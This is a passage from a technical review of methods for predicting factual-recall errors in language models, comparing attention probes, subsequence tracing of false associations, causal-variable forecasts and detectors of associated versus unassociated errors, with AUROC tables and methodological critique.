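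They used more than 40,000 questions from ten datasets and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the attention forecast with two simpler ones, based on confidence (the probability the model gives to its own answer) and popularity (the number of links on the subject's Wikidata page). The table shows AUROC for the largest model on the seven datasets whose questions have one constraint. Popularity figures were not available for the last three of these seven.

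| Question | Popularity | Confidence | Attention | Attention and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | – | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Organisation's headquarters | – | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
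| Person's native language | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Across the three models, confidence did better than attention in 14 of 21 comparisons, and attention did better in six, all on citizenship or native language. The 0.98 for native language is so high that attention may be predicting something other than recall. Accuracy on birth years rose from 18% in the smallest model to 66% in the largest, but accuracy on native languages stayed between 46% and 48%, which is odd if the errors came from missing knowledge. The scoring required the model's text to begin with exactly the expected words, so a right answer in a longer sentence would count as an error. Attention might then predict how the model phrases its answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is strict.

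On questions with two constraints, attention predicted errors better than confidence in six of nine comparisons. Attention can also indicate which constraint the answer will violate, whereas confidence gives only one figure for the whole answer.

In the two smaller models, on most datasets, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all the layers. An operator could therefore stop a run that is likely to fail and save about half its computing time. In the largest model, using only the early layers made the forecast slightly worse.

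These results don't establish that weak attention causes errors. Attention weights also predicted a basketball player's popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, so the probe may partly be detecting obscurity. The probe usually beat the popularity baseline by a clear margin, but that baseline uses links on a Wikidata page, which are a crude measure of how often a name appeared in training. With one probe trained on all seven kinds of question, AUROC on football teams in the largest model fell to 0.71, below the popularity baseline's 0.76.

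Weak attention could also be a symptom rather than a cause. Ferrando and colleagues lowered attention to known names by steering with the unknown-entity feature, so a failure to recognise a name might both reduce attention and leave the model without the fact. To test whether weak attention is necessary for the failure, researchers could raise attention to the name in failing runs and count the corrected answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues left such interventions to future work. They also found errors in which the model attended to the constraint and still failed, which weak attention cannot explain.

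### Wrong answers triggered by part of the prompt

One candidate is a strong but false association. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that models give wrong answers when a false association is frequent enough to outweigh the true one. In their opening example, the model Olmo-7B has to name a successful singer born in New York whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the model names singers born elsewhere. If the prompt also says that the singer never watched *The Lion King*, "Elton John" becomes more likely, because he composed songs for the film.

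Sun and colleagues measure associations between parts of the prompt and parts of the output. A part, which they call a subsequence, is any selection of tokens in their original order, and the tokens need not be adjacent. The association between a prompt part $s$ and an output part $o$ is

$$\Psi(o, s) = \ln \frac{P(o \text{ in output} \mid s \text{ in prompt})}{P(o \text{ in output})}$$

As an invented example, suppose "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of all outputs but in 3% of outputs for prompts containing "Lion", "King" and "El". Then $\Psi = \ln 30 \approx 3.4$. If the strongest association with "Elvis Crespo" is 2.0 and the two names are equally common overall, "Elton John" is about $e^{1.4} \approx 4$ times as likely as "Elvis Crespo".

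In the full account, the associations of all the parts add up, and the answer with the larger total wins. Adding them assumes that the parts occur independently, which can't be strictly true because any prompt that contains "Lion" and "King" also contains "Lion". The researchers offer this step as an intuition, not a proof.

Their tracing algorithm starts from a prompt and the wrong phrase that the model produced. It creates 512 variants of the prompt by replacing random tokens with others that have similar vectors, such as "died" or "founded" for "born". The model answers every variant, and the algorithm computes $\Psi$ between each token of the original prompt and the wrong phrase. It keeps the 20 best tokens, extends each with another token from the prompt, and keeps the 20 best pairs. It continues in this way until adding tokens no longer improves the score.

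In the worked example, a user gave GPT-4o a link to a paper on the preprint server arXiv and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead summarized a famous paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization". The algorithm traced the error to pieces of the link, including the server's name, "pdf" and the first few digits of the paper's number, but not to the word "Summarize". When the researchers surrounded similar links with random characters, or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still identified the paper as "Adam". They note that other well-known papers can appear too, so the trigger seems to bring up a famous machine learning paper from about that time.

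To compare their algorithm with other attribution methods, Sun and colleagues kept the half of the prompt's tokens that each method ranked as most responsible for the error. They filled the rest of the prompt in four different ways and counted how often the model produced the wrong phrase again. The other methods included attention weights, LIME (which measures the effect of removing words), gradient SHAP (which uses the gradient of the output) and ReAgent (which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives).

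| Method | Llama 70B, average of seven tasks | Llama 70B, biographies | Olmo-7B, average of seven tasks | Olmo-7B, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence tracing | 46.5% | 29% | 42.5% | 17.3% |
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 0.7% | 24.0% | 0.2% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 3.3% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Gradient SHAP | 19.2% | 4.9% | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| ReAgent | too slow to finish | too slow to finish | 23.7% (five tasks; too slow to finish the other two) | 0.3% |

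The advantage is large, but the tracing algorithm searches for almost exactly what the comparison measures. The other methods explain one output in one context and weren't designed to find triggers that work elsewhere. The main comparison also has no random control, so it doesn't show how often the wrong phrase would return if researchers kept an arbitrary half of the prompt. That matters most for tasks with few plausible answers. On one numerical task, the half chosen by attention weights reproduced the Llama error 58.4% of the time. Biographies are closer to factual recall, and their errors are harder to reproduce by accident, so the 29% is better evidence than the average.

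The researchers then checked the associations against training data. Olmo-7B suits this because its developers published its training text, about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For each trigger, Sun and colleagues calculated the share of documents containing it that also contained the wrong phrase. This share had a correlation of 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error.

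This supports a link between the errors and the data, though a common phrase might appear often in both documents and outputs regardless of the trigger. Pairing each wrong phrase with a trigger from another question would show how much of the correlation is due to how common the phrases are. The check also counted associations only for the wrong answers. The theory is that the false association outweighs the true one, so the researchers would need the same count for the right answers. If "Elvis Crespo" had the stronger association in the documents, frequency alone could not explain why the model preferred "Elton John".

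The account explains errors in terms of the input and the training data. It can identify the words that trigger "Elton John" and perhaps the documents that taught the model the link, but not the heads or MLPs that carry it. The paper proves that a transformer can represent many subsequences as nearly perpendicular directions and connect them to outputs, but this proof doesn't show that Olmo works this way. The error "Sydney" could involve a frequent association with Australia whether the early MLPs or the late attention heads favor that answer.

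A further result concerns training. In a simplified model, the pressure to correct an association has an upper bound proportional to

$$P(s \text{ in the data}) \times \big|\text{predicted probability} - \text{actual frequency}\big|$$

where both terms in the difference refer to the next token after $s$. For the same size of mistake, the bound is a thousand times lower for a part of the text that is a thousand times rarer. This would help explain why models keep making errors about obscure subjects.

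Tracing starts from a known wrong answer, so it isn't yet a forecast. However, a trigger predicts the specific wrong answer that other prompts containing it will produce, which few of the other diagnoses are meant to do. The researchers tested this on artificial prompts, many of them nonsense. It would be more informative to find a trigger in one natural question, search for other natural questions that contain it, and count how many produce the same error.

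### Whether causal variables predict better

Attention weights and H-neuron activity only correlate with errors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce its right answers predict errors better. Many internal patterns may distinguish right from wrong answers on one set of prompts, but there is no particular reason to expect a pattern the model doesn't use to remain informative when the prompts change.

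They first searched for a subspace of the activations that carries the information needed for the answer, so that patching it from one question into another changes the answer to match the first question. Makelov and colleagues used the same search method to find directions with dormant routes, so a strong effect on the output would not by itself prove that the model normally uses the subspace. Prediction on new questions is a separate check.

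Their most successful forecast, counterfactual simulation, copies the subspace's value from the run being judged into runs on $k$ questions that the model is known to answer correctly:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_{i \leftarrow x} = y(x)\,\big]$$

Here $y(x)$ is the model's answer to the new question $x$, and $y_{i \leftarrow x}$ is its answer to known question $i$ after the copy. If the copied value makes the model answer $y(x)$ in most of these runs, the usual mechanism seems to have produced the answer, and the method predicts that $y(x)$ is correct. This takes $k$ extra runs for each question, and the model has to answer first, so the forecast comes later than one based on attention.

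Huang and colleagues tested five tasks, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. RAVEL, which asks about attributes of entities, is the closest to factual recall. They trained or set up each method on familiar prompts, then changed the language of the prompts or the worked examples at the start. These changes lowered the model's accuracy from 90% to 86% and 78%. The table gives AUROC on test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

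| Forecast on RAVEL | Familiar prompts | New language | New worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, best of four versions | 0.836 | 0.908 | 0.739 |
| Probe on background variables | 0.859 | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.895 | 0.808 | 0.858 |
| Probe on the causal variable | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.908–0.924 | 0.939 | 0.931 |

The cleanest comparison is between the two probes that were trained in the same way and both score 0.895 on familiar prompts. When the prompts change, the probe on the causal variable is ahead by 0.10 and 0.06. This is good evidence that it matters whether the model uses the information a detector reads.

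Another method, value probing, measured how clearly the causal variable took one of its known values. It scored only 0.603 on familiar RAVEL prompts, so a forecast can still be poor if it uses the right location badly.

A strong causal effect on the answer isn't enough to predict errors either. Huang and colleagues found that some representations in early layers had large effects on the answer but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. The vector that identifies the country as Australia would be an example. Replacing it changes the answer, but it may be identical in runs that produce "Canberra" and "Sydney".

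The paper's advice for choosing a method is less favorable to causal variables. It recommends confidence, followed by probes, for tasks based on memorization, including RAVEL. This conflicts with the RAVEL results, where counterfactual simulation did best under all three conditions. The advice fits better for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, where confidence scored 0.810 on familiar prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.785. The researchers had identified only the multiple-choice mechanism that the MMLU questions share, not the mechanism for recalling each fact. Forecasting from causal variables requires finding a relevant variable first.

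Counterfactual simulation also measures how the answer moves through the model rather than whether it is true. Suppose the value copied from the "Sydney" run makes the model answer "Sydney" to questions about the capitals of France and Italy. The score would be high, and the method would wrongly predict a correct answer. It can detect the "Sydney" error only if the error disturbs the usual mechanism.

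### Errors that resemble correct recall

Results from Cheang and colleagues suggest that many errors do not disturb it. They separated associated errors, such as giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, from unassociated ones, in which the answer depends little on the subject. They trained a separate detector for each kind on 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers, and tested it on 200 of each. The table shows average AUROC over five random splits.

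| Detector's input | Llama-3-8B, associated | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's vector | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's vector | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

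Attention can be used to detect unassociated errors well, but associated errors hardly at all. Cheang and colleagues say this challenges the idea that strong attention to the subject indicates a right answer. In Llama-3, as much information flowed from "Barack Obama" to the end of the prompt in associated errors as in correct recall.

Both sets of results can be right, because a detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors. If a share $p$ of the errors are associated, a single detector has

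$$\text{AUROC} = p \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{assoc}} + (1-p) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{unassoc}}$$

In Llama-3, 16% of the errors were associated. A detector that matched the attention scores in the table would reach $0.16 \times 0.58 + 0.84 \times 0.92 \approx 0.87$ overall, even though it would be close to chance on the associated errors. A real detector would probably do worse, because including associated errors in the training data lowered the score on unassociated ones from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

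The mix of errors also changes with the subject's popularity. Associated errors made up about 29% of errors for subjects with the most visited Wikipedia pages, but only about 1% for those with the least visited. A detector tested mostly on obscure subjects will therefore seem to work better than it does on the famous people and places that users may ask about more often.

The low scores are hard to interpret because the sorting rule counted errors as associated only if they depended on attention to the subject more than the average correct answer did. This removed errors with weak dependence, which are the ones an attention detector could catch. The rule may also have created an artificial difference between the remaining errors and the correct answers. Suppose correct answers are spread evenly around their average on the measure used for sorting, and associated errors are distributed like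 the upper half of them. That measure would then distinguish the errors with an AUROC of 0.75, because each error would score higher than all of the lower half and, on average, half of the upper half. A trained probe could exploit this difference, so even the 0.69 for the last token's vector might be partly due to the sorting.

The high scores need a similar check. A detector using only page views detected unassociated errors in Llama-3 with an AUROC of 0.87, and the internal detectors improved on that by only 0.04 to 0.06. In Mistral, the detector using the subject's vector did worse than the one using page views. Much of the internal detectors' accuracy could therefore come from information about how famous the subject is.

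Other measurements fit the claim that associated errors resemble correct recall. At layer 25 of Llama-3, the last token's vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. The researchers argue that little information about the subject reaches the last token in an unassociated error, so its vector mostly reflects the wording that the prompts share.

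A training experiment gives the most practical evidence. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3 to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined questions that had led to associated errors (28%) about as often as questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%).

Forecasts based on the strength of recall are therefore likely to catch errors from missing knowledge but overlook those from misapplied knowledge. To predict the second kind, researchers could look at the relation instead of the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues treated the name as the only constraint in most of their datasets. In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the model's attention to "born" might be a more useful signal. Researchers could also borrow from subsequence tracing by replacing "born" with "studied" and checking whether the model still answers "Chicago". If the answer never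 changes, it probably follows from the name alone. This test would wrongly flag some correct answers about people who studied where they were born, but it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Counterfactual simulation would also need a separate test on each kind of error. Huang and colleagues did not divide the RAVEL errors this way, so their high scores could come mainly from detecting unassociated errors. If the model produces "Chicago" through the same causal variable as a correct birthplace, the method should fail to detect the error. If it still detected associated errors, the variable would have to carry more than the strength of the association, and researchers could look for what differs between the two runs.
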